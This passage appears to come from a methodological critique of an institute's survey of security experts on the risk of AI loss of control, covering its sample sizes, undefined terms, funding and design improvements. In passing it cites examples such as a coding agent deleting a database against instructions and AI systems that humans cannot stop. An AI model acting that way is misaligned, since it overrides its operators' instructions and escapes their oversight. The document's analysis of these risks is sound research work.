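The institute asked people how much risk of an AI-caused catastrophe they would accept for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI, then compared each person's limit with that person's own estimate of the risk by 2050. It reports that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk at or above their limit. About 35% of respondents set their limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a figure.

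Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put it in the same range and 22 put it lower. The 61% combines the first two groups, or 34 people, who were less than a third of all participants. Only the first group, 45% of the 56, clearly thought the risk was too high. Retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, nevertheless write in the foreword that "a majority of respondents" put the risk at or above their own limit. Even if the 56 had been a random sample, the 61% would have had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the true share could have been below half.

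The comparison isn't specifically about loss of control either, since misuse could also cause a catastrophe. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili said the result was about humans losing control of AI, which goes beyond the answers the report describes.

The survey still supports the earlier argument that an agency's inaction is weak evidence of disbelief. The 25 include people who judge the danger excessive while the government is adopting AI as fast as it can, and some of them may work in the agencies doing so. Only 10% of respondents would prioritize developing AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous. An official who wouldn't can still buy such systems at work, because one person's opinion doesn't decide what a department buys.

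The more specific finding about regaining control has a similar problem, because only 42 of the 111 respondents answered the cybersecurity questions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in their main discussion that "respondents lacked confidence" that operators could restore safe behavior, without giving the smaller number there. Cybersecurity Dive's *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs’ claims, experts say* (2026) also attributes several of the cybersecurity results to respondents in general. The 42 chose to answer these questions and were mostly specialists, so they may know more about containing software than their colleagues do, but they don't represent all 111. Their doubts do match those of the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

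### What counts as "outside human control"

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't define "outside human control". A respondent might have thought of a coding agent that deletes a database against instructions, or of a superintelligent system that nobody can ever stop. Military readers could also have thought of AI speeding up operational decisions beyond human command, which 62% put among their top three concerns in the section on warfare. A commander who can't keep up with a perfectly obedient system has lost control in one sense, even though the system has no aims of its own.

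Suppose two officials agree that there is an 80% chance of a damaging but recoverable incident within ten years and a 5% chance of a permanent loss of control. If a survey asks them about AI operating outside human control, one could think of the incident and answer 80%, while the other thinks of permanent loss and answers 5%. The survey would then record a large disagreement even though the two agree. Some of the spread from 15% to 75% could come from this. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that answers clustered at both ends. Two readings of the question might produce that pattern, but so could real disagreement.

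The catastrophe estimates suggest that many respondents were imagining something milder than permanent loss of control. Someone who gave loss of control a 33% chance within ten years and an AI-caused catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050 must believe that no more than about 15% of such losses of control would kill 10 million people by 2050. That makes sense if most of the incidents are recoverable, but it would be an odd view for someone imagining powerful AI that humans could never bring back under control. These estimates are a reason for caution about the press release's phrase "no way to regain it" until the institute publishes the question.

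Six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which counts as a loss of control under the broad definition. Tkeshelashvili said she was sure that this and similar incidents would have influenced the results. Anyone who used the broad definition should presumably now answer close to 100%, while someone who meant a permanent loss of control might barely change their estimate.

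Surveys differ in what they count as a catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged 24 AI risks and found that 18 of them had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes over five years. The study defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or had intangible effects on the scale of civilization. A financial crash that cost more than $100 billion but killed no one would meet that definition, but not the one in the institute's survey. The two groups of experts also differed, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between their answers comes from the definition.

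### Who was invited and who paid

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say in an appendix on limitations that they recruited people through professional networks and other participants' suggestions, and that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. Their figures support this, since about 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. Technology or technology policy was a main area of expertise for 55%, and intelligence for 16%. The institute's invitations favored people interested in AI, much as RAND's invitations to its exercises did.

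This bias affects the survey's median more than its finding that 87% of respondents give loss of control a chance of at least 10%. Suppose officials who hold that view are three times as likely to take part as those who don't. The 87% would then correspond to about 69% of all officials, still a clear majority. The true figure would fall to half only if they were almost seven times as likely to take part. The median response was 33%. If officials who give at least that probability are three times as likely to take part, only 25% of all officials would hold that view, although half of the respondents do. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that many officials with an interest in AI see at least a 10% chance, but shouldn't treat 33% as the typical official's estimate.

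The appendix lists two other possible distortions. The 16 people who answered in interviews may have given more respectable answers than they would have given alone. The institute also showed everyone the answer options in the same order, and people tend to favor options near the top of a list. Without the questionnaire, outsiders can't tell whether the 72% figure for misuse is partly due to its place in the list.

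The appendix doesn't discuss the survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and was also a partner in the wider project. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), in which the two organizations announced it, lists "a catastrophic AI loss of control scenario" among the project's subjects. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the Future of Life Institute's work on AI and national security, later called the results a "wake up call for policymakers". The lead authors had argued in an earlier paper that loss of control should be a national security priority.

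Tkeshelashvili and colleagues disclose the support on the first pages and say that they alone are responsible for the analysis. The sponsors' interests are more likely to have affected which questions the survey asked, who was willing to answer and which results went into the headlines than whether respondents answered truthfully. Findings that don't serve those interests deserve somewhat more trust. Two examples are that respondents ranked misuse first, when a first place for loss of control would have been more useful to organizations worried about it, and that they gave low estimates for extinction.

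### Serving and former officials

The report combines current and former officials in a single figure. Co-author Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said at the launch that "many" respondents were still in government, but the report doesn't give their number or show their answers separately.

Of the respondents, 87% had government experience and 87% saw at least a 10% chance of loss of control, but the two groups are not the same people. If all 111 answered, each group had about 97 people. Even if all 14 or so who gave a lower estimate were current or former officials, about 86% of those with government experience would still have said 10% or more. The main result therefore doesn't depend on the academics and private-sector experts in the sample.

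No such reassurance is possible for serving officials, because nobody outside the project knows how many took part. If there were 30, and all 14 estimates below 10% came from them, only 53% of the serving officials would have said 10% or more. That is an extreme case, but serving officials could well be less worried than former ones, who may have moved into jobs studying AI risk or left because they disagreed with the government's approach. Serving officials could also be more worried, since they may have seen classified test results.

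The institute could easily settle much of this by publishing the two groups' answers separately, as long as the groups are large enough to protect people's identities. It has already invited outside researchers to propose further analysis of the data.

### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed a larger group, 350 foreign policy experts, but asked less about control. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal summarize what the experts expected of AI and its governance by 2035. The summary gives no estimate of the chance that humans will lose control of AI, so it can't be used to check the 33%.

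The nearest result is that more than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change in how governments handle AI. Officials can believe this without expecting an accident, just as a fire chief may think that only a large fire would persuade the council to tighten the building code, without expecting one soon. "Accident" could also cover events in which nobody loses control of an AI agent, such as a faulty medical system or a crash in financial markets.

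The two surveys agree more about whether governments can cope with AI. Only 5% of the council's experts expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up. The institute's respondents most often named slow response (59%) and legal and regulatory frameworks (48%) as the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats. Some wrote that no framework exists for acting on a warning of loss of control. Respondents in both surveys also worried about regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials supposed to oversee them.

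The agreement gives some support to the view that officials may fail to act because they lack the means rather than because they see no danger. It is weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent findings, because both organizations draw on American foreign policy and security circles and may have asked some of the same people. The council's experts also may not be officials, so their survey is better evidence of opinion around the national security establishment than inside it.

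### A better survey

A more reliable survey would randomly sample serving officials. Researchers would need staff lists from the defense, intelligence, foreign affairs and homeland security bodies, and would draw names from each, including people whose work has nothing to do with AI. About 400 answers would give a margin of error of roughly five percentage points if most of the people selected replied. Researchers should report senior officials' answers separately, because a department's leaders influence its documents more than its junior staff do.

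Each question needs a date and a fixed definition, and the three degrees of loss of control described at the start would work well as definitions. Researchers could ask for the probability that an AI system will act in ways its operators cannot stop and cause more than $1.4 billion in damage by the end of 2030, and by the end of 2036. They could ask separately about a permanent loss of control. They could also ask the same questions about misuse, so that readers could compare the probabilities. An open question about the greatest dangers from AI should come first, to show who thinks of loss of control unprompted.

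Researchers can also measure the effect of their wording. They could give a random half of the officials the vague phrase "outside human control" and the other half a precise definition. If the first group's median was 33% and the second's was 8%, most of the apparent alarm would come from the phrase. They should also randomize the order of the answer options. The easiest improvement is to publish the full questionnaire. GovAI's *Appendix B*, from an older survey of the American public, is a good model. It reproduces the text respondents saw, including a definition of "global risk", and gives both raw results and results weighted to represent American adults.

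A survey could also ask officials, "Have you ever left a concern about loss of control out of a text you were drafting or clearing, and if so, why?" For anyone who studies official documents, the answers would be more useful than all the probability estimates, because they would show how often worried officials write nothing on the subject. At present, readers have to guess that figure when a document doesn't mention loss of control.

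Agencies might refuse to take part, and intelligence services can't hand over lists of their staff. Agencies could draw the sample themselves and let an outside body collect the answers, but officials would have to trust that their superiors couldn't identify them. Otherwise, the survey would measure what officials consider safe to say, which their documents already show.

Researchers could repeat the survey every year to see whether opinions follow events, elections or new models. With 400 people each time, they could detect a change of about seven percentage points. They would have to keep the questions identical, since a new definition could easily produce a larger change. Meanwhile, the institute could put its original questions to the same 111 people again. They would still be unrepresentative, but any change in their answers since July 2026 could not be due to different people being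 asked.
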